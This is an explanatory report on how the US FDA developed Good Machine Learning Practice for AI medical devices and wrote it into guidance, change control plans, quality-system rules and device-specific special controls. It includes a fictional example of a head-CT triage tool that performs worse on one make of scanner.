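# How the US FDA Took Good Machine Learning Practice into Its Policy on AI Medical Devices

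## What is Good Machine Learning Practice, and how did it enter FDA policy?

Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) is a set of ten principles for developing, testing and monitoring medical devices that use machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its rules from example data. A typical example is a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram after training on thousands of earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices manufacturers may sell in the country, published the principles in October 2021 with its Canadian and British counterparts. Manufacturers are not legally required to follow them. FDA arrived at the principles while working on the narrower problem of how to handle software that changes after the agency has authorised it.

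### How a device reaches the market

FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, brought GMLP into the agency's policy. It described FDA's existing system and the problem of regulating modifications to AI software. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. If it does this without being part of a hardware device, regulators call it software as a medical device (SaMD). Before first selling such a product, the manufacturer generally sends FDA a marketing submission, and the type of submission depends largely on the device's risk.

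A manufacturer gets 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no such equivalent. Once FDA grants it, later products of the same kind can go through 510(k) by comparison with that device. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices, and the manufacturer has to support safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself rather than a comparison with another. Some low- and moderate-risk devices are exempt from review before sale.

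Each route ends in a decision about one version of a product. For a cleared device, FDA expects a new submission when a software change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical function or performance. This works tolerably for software that rarely changes. But developers improve machine learning software by retraining it on new data, and FDA expected that many such changes would need a new review under its existing guidance. The manufacturer must then either file repeatedly or leave a worse model in use.

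Software that keeps learning after sale is harder still. FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which return the same result each time for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. An adaptive program may read the same scan differently in June than it did in January, so it is no longer the version that reviewers examined. Nearly all the algorithms FDA had authorised by 2019 were locked. But test results from before the sale gradually become a less reliable guide to a locked model's performance too, because patients, scanners and clinical habits change.

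### The 2019 discussion paper

FDA proposed to oversee the product from design through use to withdrawal, an approach it calls total product life cycle (TPLC). The agency would set clear expectations on quality systems and GMLP and review the product before sale. It would then expect the manufacturer to monitor the product, manage the risk of each change, and report on how the product performed in practice. The manufacturer could submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), listing the changes it expected to make and the method for making them safely. For changes within the plan, the manufacturer would need to keep a record in its files but not make a new submission. The plan could not cover every change. For example, a manufacturer could not use it to turn a program that tracks how scars heal into one that diagnoses melanoma.

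GMLP mattered to this bargain. If FDA lets a manufacturer retrain a model without coming back for review, it has to trust the way the manufacturer gathers data and tests the new version. FDA used GMLP as the name for those habits, which it called "akin to good software engineering practices or quality system practices". It gave four examples:

- data relevant to the clinical problem and to current practice;
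- consistent data collection that fits the intended use and the planned changes;
- proper separation between the data for training, tuning and testing;
- suitable clarity for users about the output and the algorithm.

The paper named Good Machine Learning Practice and outlined it briefly, but did not yet set out a code of practice. FDA asked readers what else it should include and how the agency could support its development. The paper was not even a draft guidance and did not commit FDA to anything. The agency also warned that the full scheme might need new powers from Congress.

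### A unit for digital health

FDA announced the Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE) on 22 September 2020, between the proposal and the plan that followed it. *A New Step for the FDA in Regulating Digital Health Products* (Gowda, 2020) points out that Scott Gottlieb, the previous FDA commissioner, had outlined such a centre two years earlier. The DHCoE led FDA's work on GMLP and sits inside the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of FDA that regulates devices. According to FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence*, the DHCoE's staff work on policy, cybersecurity, AI, research priorities and alignment with foreign regulators, and they advise the teams that review submissions. They do not decide whether a product may go on sale.

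Bakul Patel was director of the DHCoE when the Action Plan appeared in January 2021. The current director is Rick Abramson, a radiologist whose appointment became public in February 2026. Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role* noted that he had been chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, which sells AI for radiology. FDA referred to him as director in August 2026, when the DHCoE published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI.

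### The 2021 Action Plan

The 2019 paper drew hundreds of comments. FDA replied in January 2021 with its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan*, which pairs each of five actions with a request from commenters.

Commenters liked the idea of GMLP but worried about duplication, since several bodies were already writing standards for medical AI. These included working groups at the engineers' institute IEEE, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the American and British standards bodies for medical technology. JD Supra (2019) reported that manufacturers and industry associations largely urged FDA to align with such groups and clarify its own expectations. FDA had its own reason to want one settled set of practices. It wrote in the plan that these complex products would be easier to oversee if manufacturers followed established practices.

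In return, FDA promised only to "encourage harmonization" by taking a larger part in standards committees and expert communities, and to link the work to its cybersecurity programme. It did not promise to write the practices itself or to require them. The ten principles published nine months later went somewhat further than FDA had promised.

Other parts of the plan moved more slowly. FDA meant to publish draft guidance on change plans in 2021. By that October it was aiming for fiscal year 2022, according to a law firm's commentary, McDermott's *FDA Issues Good Machine Learning Practice Guiding Principles*. The draft appeared in April 2023. The three regulators behind GMLP also agreed a further set of principles on openness towards users, which the British agency, MHRA, published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

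| Action | What FDA undertook in January 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A framework suited to changing software | Draft guidance on PCCPs | Draft in April 2023, final guidance in December 2024 |
| GMLP | Encouragement of harmonised practices | Ten joint principles in October 2021 |
| Transparency to users | A public workshop on labelling | Joint transparency principles in June 2024 |
| Bias and robustness | Research on methods, with three university centres | The lifecycle draft guidance of January 2025, which takes up bias |
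| Performance in real use | Voluntary pilots of monitoring | A request for public comment in September 2025 |

### The ten principles

FDA issued the principles on 27 October 2021 together with Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021) presents each principle as a heading with a few lines of explanation. The list below summarizes each principle and gives a failure it guards against.

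1. People with different kinds of expertise take part throughout the product's life. Engineers working alone can build an accurate model whose answer reaches the doctor after the decision.
2. Developers follow good software engineering and security practice, with managed data, recorded decisions and methodical control of risk. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct which data produced a faulty model, or notice that an intruder has altered them.
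3. Study participants and datasets represent the patients for whom the device is meant, in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. A skin-cancer model that learned almost entirely from pale skin may miss the disease on dark skin.
4. Training data and test data are independent of each other. If scans of the same patient sit in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient, and a shared hospital or scanner can inflate the result in a similar way.
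5. The reference standard, meaning the answers against which developers mark the model, comes from the best available methods. When one hurried reader has labelled all the scans, the model learns that reader's mistakes and then earns credit for repeating them.
6. The design of the model suits the available data and the intended use. A large model with few patients to learn from can memorise them, a fault known as overfitting, and fail on the next patient.
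7. Where a person works with the model, developers look at the performance of the two together. A model that does well alone can still do harm if tired clinicians accept its errors without looking.
8. Testing takes place under clinically relevant conditions. Results from clean research images say little about blurred ones from a busy emergency department.
9. Users get clear, essential information, including the model's known limits and its performance in relevant subgroups. Without it a doctor may use on a child a tool that its maker tested only on adults.
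10. Manufacturers monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. Accuracy can fall unnoticed after a hospital buys new scanners, and a hasty retraining can add a bias that the original model did not have.

The list is much broader than the four examples from 2019, which dealt mainly with data. The principles also cover the people who build the device and those who use it. The discussion paper treated monitoring as a part of the life-cycle approach separate from GMLP, but in 2021 it became part of GMLP.

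FDA and its partners offered the principles as a foundation. They hoped that standards organisations and other bodies would adopt practices proven in other sectors, adapt them to medicine, and create new ones where nothing suitable existed. The results might then inform regulation. The principles use general wording to suit that purpose. A sample should be of "adequate size" and datasets "appropriately independent", with no figure or test for either, so two manufacturers could both claim to follow the principles and do quite different things. McDermott called them "not formal or binding" and found the concepts not necessarily new. The firm thought the harder task was turning them into concrete procedures within existing quality-system rules. It also pointed out a practical problem with the fifth principle, since some diseases have no universally accepted reference standard.

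### The international version

The regulators had named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national authorities align their requirements, as one body that could advance the work. IMDRF published its own ten principles on 27 January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, described them as "practically identical" to those of 2021. That is fair for the headings, but the detailed text of IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is more demanding in several places.

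The first principle now begins with a clear understanding of the device's intended use. Under the fourth, developers should also do external validation (testing on data from outside the original setting) in proportion to the risk. Under the fifth, developers should now use a reference standard that is fit for purpose, instead of the "best available" one, and write down why they chose it.

The largest change is to the seventh principle, which in 2021 applied where a model had a "human in the loop". The IMDRF text drops that condition and requires developers to assess the device in its intended setting, with attention to over-reliance, user error, foreseeable misuse and how far the device acts by itself. The new text is also more flexible on monitoring, requiring an "appropriate level" with a focus based on risk.

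IMDRF also added a passage on generative AI, which device regulation barely addressed in 2021. A manufacturer may build its product on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. The manufacturer may then be unable to show what data that model was trained on, which makes several of the principles hard to satisfy.

FDA now directs readers to the IMDRF text on its web page for *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, and describes that text as building on the 2021 principles. In April 2026, IMDRF released a more detailed draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), with an appendix that links the GMLP principles to steps in a product's life cycle.

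### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

FDA's newest documents call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Executive Order 14434, which the President issued on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and FDA (2026) began doing so in new public documents on 16 November. Existing guidance remains in effect as written, and the order creates no new requirement for manufacturers.

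## What does the January 2025 draft guidance ask manufacturers to show?

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a 64-page draft for public comment, describes what a marketing submission for an AI-enabled device should contain. For each of the nine parts of the submission it covers, the draft explains why FDA wants the information, what the manufacturer should include and where in the submission it belongs. As in all FDA guidance, "should" indicates a recommendation.

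The draft mentions GMLP by name in only two places. In the introduction, FDA lists it among earlier efforts that the draft continues, and in the section on validation, it quotes the seventh principle, on the performance of the human and the AI together. Most of the other principles appear unnamed, as requests for evidence. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) similarly describes the draft as an addition to earlier, less formal recommendations on good machine learning practice.

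### Five terms

AI developers often use "validation" to mean the stage in which they tune a model and choose the best version. FDA uses the word as its device regulations do, to mean objective evidence that the finished device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. It asks manufacturers not to call tuning "validation" in a submission. A company that reported "validation accuracy" in the developers' sense would be reporting results on data it had used to tune the model or choose the best version.

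**Development.** This covers training, tuning and the developers' internal checks. "Test data" means only the data for the evaluation that follows.

FDA defines AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. It can affect all patients or only some of them, who may differ from the rest by sex, age, hospital or the type of scanner used. In FDA's example, every melanoma in a set of skin photographs has a ruler beside it, so a model can learn to detect the ruler. If the test photographs have the same flaw, its test score will be misleadingly high.

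**Data drift** occurs when the inputs to a device come to differ from those its developers used. It is one cause of the falling accuracy that the tenth GMLP principle addresses.

**Transparency** requires that information reach the right people in a form they can understand and act on. FDA warns that more information can make matters worse, since a badly designed visual explanation of a model's output may mislead the user. It also warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

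### The device, its users and its risks

A submission opens with the device description, where FDA wants a plain statement that the device uses AI. The manufacturer then describes the device's inputs and outputs, the equipment it works with, its place in the clinical workflow and how much it automates compared with current care. The manufacturer also describes the users and their training, including the people who install and maintain the product. If a hospital can change settings such as an alert threshold, the manufacturer explains who may change them and how other users will learn of the change. Reviewers need these details because the same output carries different risks depending on who acts on it.

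The manufacturer can show the user interface with screenshots, sample reports or a video. FDA wants to see what information users get and when, partly because manufacturers often rely on a warning or a screen layout to control a risk.

Labelling includes the manual and other material that accompanies the device. FDA asks that it give the sources, sites, sample sizes and demographics of the development data, and similar details for the test data. Performance figures should come with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. The label should also give known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease that only a few training patients had. Installation instructions can need to define data fields precisely, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other the patient's own report.

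The risk assessment covers the whole period of use, from installation onwards. FDA is especially concerned with information that is missing, unclear or easy to misread. If a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should run formal human factors tests, in which intended users work with the device. Otherwise, it may choose how to show that users can find and apply the information.

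### The data and the model

FDA treats the model as part of the device's mechanism of action. Since data shape the model, reviewers want to know how the manufacturer collected, cleaned, labelled, stored and divided the data. FDA asks for the names of the clinical sites, the dates of collection, the reasons for excluding cases and an explanation of any synthetic (artificially generated) data. Manufacturers may remove faulty records from the training data, but they should process test data only as the finished device would process real inputs.

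If clinicians supplied the reference standard, the submission should state how many took part, their qualifications, what they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. FDA is more specific about independent data than it was in 2021. Test data should generally come from different sites than development data, and the developers should have no access to the test data. FDA also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. A manufacturer with foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

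The model description covers the architecture, input features, training method, choice of thresholds and any pre-trained model the company built on, including that model's training data. FDA wants enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model. Reviewers use the description to look for likely weaknesses and decide which tests the device needs.

### Validation

The company should finalize its study protocol and statistical plan before testing begins. FDA asks for success criteria, a justified sample size and measures that keep the developers from seeing the test data. The study should normally compare the limit of a 95% confidence interval with the performance goal, because a point estimate does not reflect uncertainty. The company should not adjust the model based on the results, and it has to explain any difference between the version it tested and the version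 it will sell.

A device can perform well on average but badly for a particular group, so FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and sometimes by the user's skill. A subgroup needs to be large enough for its own statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about it, but each should include a reasonable number of patients.

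An appendix describes a less obvious way that test results can mislead. Two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as poor in quality. That app scores better, perhaps only because it excluded the difficult cases. FDA recommends counting the rejected images and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong.

How much the test involves people depends on the device's role. For software that acts largely alone, the model's accuracy may matter most. For software that helps doctors interpret images, FDA usually looks first to a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

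### Monitoring, security and the public summary

A monitoring plan describes how the manufacturer will detect any fall in performance from drift or other changes after sale, look for the cause, correct it and tell users. Clinicians may not notice the fall themselves. For example, if a device predicts an illness months ahead, the doctor who later sees the outcome may never have seen the prediction.

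But FDA asks for the monitoring plan only from manufacturers that choose monitoring as a way to control risk. It generally does not require a plan for 510(k) clearance unless the special controls for that type of device require one. FDA may create such a control in a De Novo decision, and it can make monitoring a condition of premarket approval (PMA).

FDA lists cybersecurity attacks that exploit the model. An attacker might plant false training data, craft an input that fools the model, or extract private information from it. The manufacturer should test the device with malformed inputs, try to break into it, and describe safeguards such as access controls and encryption.

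The public summary is for readers outside FDA, including patients, who told the agency they were concerned about AI in their care. It should name the class of model, describe the development and test data and their demographics, and explain how the company kept the two sets separate and how it will update the model. It should not include trade secrets.

FDA suggests a model card as one optional format for the summary and the label. The card is a short, structured description of a model's purpose, performance, limits, risks and data. FDA's completed example is for fictional software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". In the example, the manufacturer tested the software on 25,000 patients from five health systems. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the software would find 168 of the 200 and wrongly flag 136 healthy people. According to the card, only 10% of participants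 were under 40. The card also describes a one-month local trial before full use and an automatic performance check every six months.

The example uses the letters A and B both for the two training hospitals and for two of the five test sites, so a reader cannot tell whether those two sites are the training hospitals.

### Comparison with the GMLP principles

The table matches each part of the submission with the closest of the ten 2021 principles. The matches are this report's, not FDA's.

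| Part of the submission | Main evidence | Closest GMLP principle |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | Users, setting, workflow, degree of automation | 7 and 8: human-AI team, clinical conditions |
| User interface and labelling | What users see, performance, limits | 9: clear information |
| Risk assessment | Hazards and controls, including misunderstanding | 2: sound engineering and risk control |
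| Data management | Sources, reference standard, separation, representativeness | 3, 4 and 5: representative data, independent tests, reference standard |
| Model description | Design, training, thresholds | 6: design suited to data and use |
| Validation | Fixed protocol, subgroups, tests with users | 3, 7 and 8: representative data, human-AI team, clinical conditions |
| Monitoring | Plan to detect and correct falling performance | 10: monitoring and retraining |
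| Cybersecurity | Threats, tests, safeguards | 2: security practice |
| Public summary | Model type, data, uncertainty, updates | 9: clear information |

The first principle, on involving different kinds of expertise throughout the product's life, has almost no counterpart in the draft guidance. FDA asks about the qualifications of the clinicians who label data and of the people who will use the device, but not about who built the model. The sixth principle has a partial counterpart. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model's design, but not to argue that it suits the available data. It does request training curves, which can reveal overfitting.

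### An invented example: one tool, two makes of scanner

In FDA's fictional heart example, the software's sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) is between 81.6% and 85.4% in every subgroup, so the example gives little idea of what to do when one group fares much worse. The following case, also fictional, illustrates what to do in that situation.

A company seeks 510(k) clearance for software that reads head CT scans and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Its test set includes one scan from each of 200 patients with bleeding, taken on one of two makes of scanner. The protocol requires the lower limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

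| Scans with bleeding | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 184 of 200 | 92% | about 87 to 95% |
| Make A | 150 of 155 | 97% | about 93 to 99% |
| Make B | 34 of 45 | 76% | about 61 to 86% |

The software passes on the overall figure, but make B supplied less than a quarter of the scans and 11 of the 16 misses. In a hospital that owns only make B scanners, the software would miss about one bleed in four. The overall 92% also depends on the mix of scanners, and would fall to about 86% with equal numbers of scans from each make. Make B's 45 scans are too few for a precise estimate, but the two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

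Under the draft, the company would report results for each scanner make and each hospital, with confidence intervals, as well as the total. It would do the same for specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that the tool correctly does not flag.

The company could investigate, because the scanner may not be the cause. Perhaps all the make B scans came from one hospital whose patients had smaller bleeds. The company would compare scanner makes within the same hospital where it can, check how many make B scans it used in training, and see whether the software's quality filter treats them differently. If it then retrains the model, it needs fresh test scans, because the old ones have influenced the design.

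**Label.** If the gap remains, the company could remove make B from the list of compatible scanners. To keep make B, it would have to persuade FDA that the tool is still safe and effective on those scanners, and put the lower figure on the label and in the public summary. A warning might not be enough, because FDA is cautious about relying on disclosure. The company also could not advertise equal performance on both makes without a study large enough to support that claim.

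After sale, the company could monitor the tool by comparing its flags with radiologists' final reports, separately for each make of scanner and including scans the tool did not flag. It would also track scanner upgrades and decide in advance what level of performance would trigger an investigation. If the company relies on this monitoring to justify selling the tool for make B, the monitoring plan belongs in the submission.

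### What the public comments said

When FDA announced the draft, it asked for comments on four matters: whether the guidance fits how developers build AI, whether the requested documents are adequate for newer technology such as generative AI, whether the approach to monitoring is right, and what information users should get. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that FDA received 46 comments. Manufacturers' groups mostly wanted a narrower document, while several groups of doctors and patients wanted a firmer one.

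AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), the two main trade associations, objected mainly to the draft's scope. They wanted FDA to limit it to deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks, and to leave simpler methods such as decision trees to its existing software guidance. MDMA also said the draft duplicated other guidance on topics such as cybersecurity and labelling, and asked for a revised draft and another round of comments, Eglovitch reported.

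The complaint about duplication is fair, since much of the draft refers readers to other FDA documents. The argument about scope is weaker. A decision tree trained on unrepresentative patients can fail other patients just as a neural network can, so complexity is a poor guide to whether a model needs subgroup tests. Risk is a better guide, and FDA promises a risk-based approach, but it does not say which recommendations low-risk products can skip. CHPA (2025), which represents makers of consumer health products, asked FDA to specify them. CHPA also doubted that details of development data would help people who buy a device without a prescription, and wanted protection for trade secrets.

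Commenters disagreed about training data. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) pointed out that FDA asks for the data behind any pre-trained model but doesn't make clear whether this includes general-purpose foundation models from other companies. It preferred that FDA focus on how the device performs. The osteopathic physicians' association AOA (2025) wanted labels to disclose the demographics and geography of the training data so that doctors can judge whether a tool suits their patients. Performance tests are stronger evidence than a description of training data, but only for the kinds of patients tested.

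The argument for the draft is based on failures like the one in the scanner example. The National Health Council, which brings together patient organisations, noted that early successes in medical imaging did not always carry over to facilities with other equipment or patients. Citing the third GMLP principle, it asked FDA to go further, saying manufacturers should correct large subgroup differences before authorisation or, where that is not feasible, disclose them on the label. According to Eglovitch, the American Medical Association welcomed the recommendations on labelling and validation and urged FDA to finalise the guidance. The medical informatics association AMIA (2025) also praised the approach.

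Clinicians' clearest criticism was about monitoring. The American College of Radiology (2025) objected that FDA encourages monitoring without requiring it, and names no specific mechanisms such as outside audits or registries. The College also wanted manufacturers to help each hospital test a device on its own patients and equipment. It proposed that FDA ask for less evidence before sale, for example by dropping some reader studies, in return for suitable monitoring afterwards. This exchange would suit problems that appear only in use, but patients would bear more of the risk until monitoring found those problems.

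## Which of these expectations are in force, and how far do they reach?

As of December 2026, no manufacturer is legally required to follow the ten GMLP principles or the January 2025 draft guidance. But FDA has written some of the same ideas into special controls, which are legally binding for particular types of device. A broader regulation on quality systems applies to almost every device manufacturer but does not mention machine learning.

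### Six routes to a manufacturer

The table ranks the ways a GMLP idea can reach a manufacturer, from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Legal force | Effect on a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| GMLP principles | None | It may follow or ignore them |
| Draft guidance | None | It learns what FDA may later recommend |
| Final guidance | Not binding | It may use another approach that satisfies the law |
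| Recognised standards | Voluntary | It can declare conformity and usually submit less documentation |
| Quality-system regulation | Binding on almost all device manufacturers | It needs sound procedures for design, testing and complaints |
| Special controls | Binding on one type of device | It has to meet specific requirements for evidence, labelling or monitoring |

Final guidance has more effect inside FDA than its legal status suggests, because staff may depart from it only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Standards can specify the procedures and tests that the GMLP principles leave open. FDA keeps a list of the standards it recognises, including ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the software life cycle. A manufacturer that falsely declares conformity to a recognised standard breaks the law.

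Advice can also affect a manufacturer through the review. If a 510(k) reviewer finds the evidence incomplete, FDA can request more and put the submission on hold. The manufacturer then has up to 180 days to answer before FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. Suppose the company with the head-scan software had reported only the software's overall sensitivity of 92%. The draft that recommends reporting results by make of scanner is not in force, but a reviewer could still ask for them, because a difference in performance between scanners bears on whether the software is as safe and effective as the earlier device. The company could argue that the results are unnecessary, or offer other evidence. But arguing may delay sales by months, so it will often be cheaper to run the analysis beforehand.

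### The draft's timetable

Comments on the lifecycle draft closed on 7 April 2025. In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, FDA's device centre put the draft on its second-priority "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permitted. A year later, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft had become one of FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. FDA had not published a final version by early December 2026.

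The centre does not always publish the guidances it ranks as top priority. It published ten of the 14 documents on its fiscal 2025 A-list and dropped the other four, according to FDA's web page *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. It also aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for this draft means by April 2028. It met that deadline for 14 of the 15 drafts it issued in fiscal 2022. However, withdrawing a draft, reopening comments or issuing a new draft also counts as action, and the manufacturers' association MDMA has requested a new draft.

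### Change plans

FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI-enabled devices is already final. The agency published it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In December 2022, Congress had given FDA explicit authority to approve these plans and had exempted changes made under them from new submissions.

A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025). The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. FDA reviews the plan as part of a 510(k), De Novo or PMA submission.

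For retraining, the manufacturer explains what will trigger it, where the new data will come from and which parts of the model may change. It also specifies which tests the new version must pass, how it will deliver the update and how it will inform users. For example, the head-scan company could plan to retrain its model on more scans from make B, and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity improved on make B and did not fall on make A. A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, whether for a single hospital or for all users.

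A PCCP is optional, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it. If the retrained model fails the agreed tests, the company cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission. Another company that uses the device as the comparison device for its own 510(k) must use the version that FDA reviewed, not the updated one.

### The quality-system rule

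FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaced an older regulation and made the international standard ISO 13485 part of US law. Manufacturers need documented procedures, including for design, risk management, validation, suppliers and complaints. The design requirements also apply to low-risk devices if software automates them, so they cover some products that FDA never reviews before sale.

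The rule gives legal force to much of the second GMLP principle, on sound engineering and risk control, and requires a manufacturer to validate its design for the intended use. But it does not specify how to separate training data from test data or which patient groups to examine, so two companies can comply with very different amounts of evidence about their models.

FDA enforces the rule mainly through inspections. It states in the lifecycle draft that it generally does not assess quality-system compliance when it reviews a 510(k) for substantial equivalence. By law, FDA generally cannot refuse clearance over a quality-system violation unless it is likely to create a serious risk to health. For a PMA, however, FDA examines how the company makes the device and usually inspects the company before approval.

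A company can still include quality-system records, such as a validation report, in a 510(k) as evidence about the device, but the reviewer generally does not check whether the company routinely follows the practices they describe. Much of GMLP concerns everyday working practices, so a 510(k) review only partly checks whether a company follows it.

### Special controls

Special controls are the most specific of these requirements. One set covers software for capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a camera that films the small bowel and a doctor reviews the video. In December 2023, FDA granted De Novo classification to NaviCam ProScan, which marks images that may show a lesion, and the controls took effect with that decision. In March 2026, FDA cleared a second product, Deep Capsule, under the same classification. FDA published the final order adding the classification to federal regulations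 on 30 November 2026 (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026).

The decision summary, FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, sets out the controls. They include:

- test data from representative patients, and from different sites than the development data;
- a clinically justified reference standard;
- results for each study site, relevant demographic group and imaging system;
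- tests of the software alone, in addition to clinical testing;
- labels that give the test results and warn against over-reliance;
- surveillance after sale, unless FDA decides that the evidence before sale makes it unnecessary.

These controls turn at least five GMLP principles into requirements. The lifecycle draft recommends separate test sites as a general practice, but for this type of device they are mandatory. A product that does not meet the controls falls outside the classification and, unless FDA classifies it separately, needs premarket approval.

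The evidence for ProScan shows why FDA wanted surveillance. Its developer, Ankon, trained the software on patients from eight Chinese institutions. In a test on 218 other patients from the same dataset, the software flagged 98% of those with lesions but correctly cleared only 37% of those without. In a second study, at seven European centres, doctors identified 98 of 105 patients with significant lesions when using the software and 83 without it. Their average reading time fell from about 34 minutes to about four with the software.

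The European study did not measure how the software performed without a doctor, and all the doctors were highly experienced. FDA thought that less experienced doctors might rely on the software too much. The agency also could not rule out differences between patient populations, since all the patients in the first test were Asian and the second study was limited to Europe. It allowed the sale but required a further study afterwards and required the label to include the results.

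Controls differ between types of device. In the Federal Register in June 2026, FDA published *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, an order for software that takes measurements from medical images and has a PCCP. The first such product estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The order requires test data to be independent of the development data, but it does not require different sites. It also requires the manufacturer to document its planned changes, assess their risks and give users a version history. The content of a PCCP is therefore partly binding for these products, though it is a recommendation elsewhere.

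FDA writes special controls for one device type at a time. An AI product that enters an older classification may face no specific control on its training data or monitoring.

### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers have to tell FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The quality-system rule also requires them to investigate complaints and correct faults. In some cases FDA can add special controls or PMA conditions, and it can order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices, chiefly those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health.

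None of these powers creates a general duty to keep measuring a model's accuracy. Reports and complaints depend on someone noticing a problem, so a fall in the head-scan software's sensitivity from 92% to 85% could go unreported for a long time.

In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, a request that created no new obligation. It asked which performance measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a response and how users affect the results. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, the request also covered ways to detect and deal with drift (*Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

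Manufacturers' groups opposed a universal monitoring requirement. AdvaMed argued that the quality-system rule already provides "robust mechanisms" for validation and surveillance and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association also wanted a risk-based approach, with the closest oversight for higher-risk devices. The association warned that rural and safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients, might lack the resources to take part, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

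AdvaMed is right that manufacturers already have duties after sale, but those duties are a poor way to find errors that nobody recognises as errors. The hospitals' concern is harder to resolve. To measure accuracy, a manufacturer needs the patient's eventual diagnosis, which is usually in the hospital's records. A monitoring requirement for manufacturers would therefore create work for hospitals too.

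### Generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test than software that marks a scan, because users can ask it almost anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA sought comment on how to assess such products. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no expectations for submissions. FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

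FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that independence ranges from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. FDA treats sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

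FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating the devices, modelled on how doctors are assessed. A manufacturer would first run benchmark tests on the finished product, not just on the foundation model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements, including clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, communication and resistance to attempts to push the software outside its intended role. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under conditions closer to clinical practice. Depending on the risk, it could use past patient data, run the software in a hospital without showing its answers to staff, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or conduct a prospective study.

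Many GMLP ideas carry over to devices built on foundation models. FDA would still want tests that fit the intended use, and it would still want results for different groups, now including speakers of different dialects. Independent testing becomes more difficult because a foundation model's training data may include questions from public benchmarks. Where no single answer is correct, the reference standard could be the consensus of a clinical panel. For monitoring, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of real answers.

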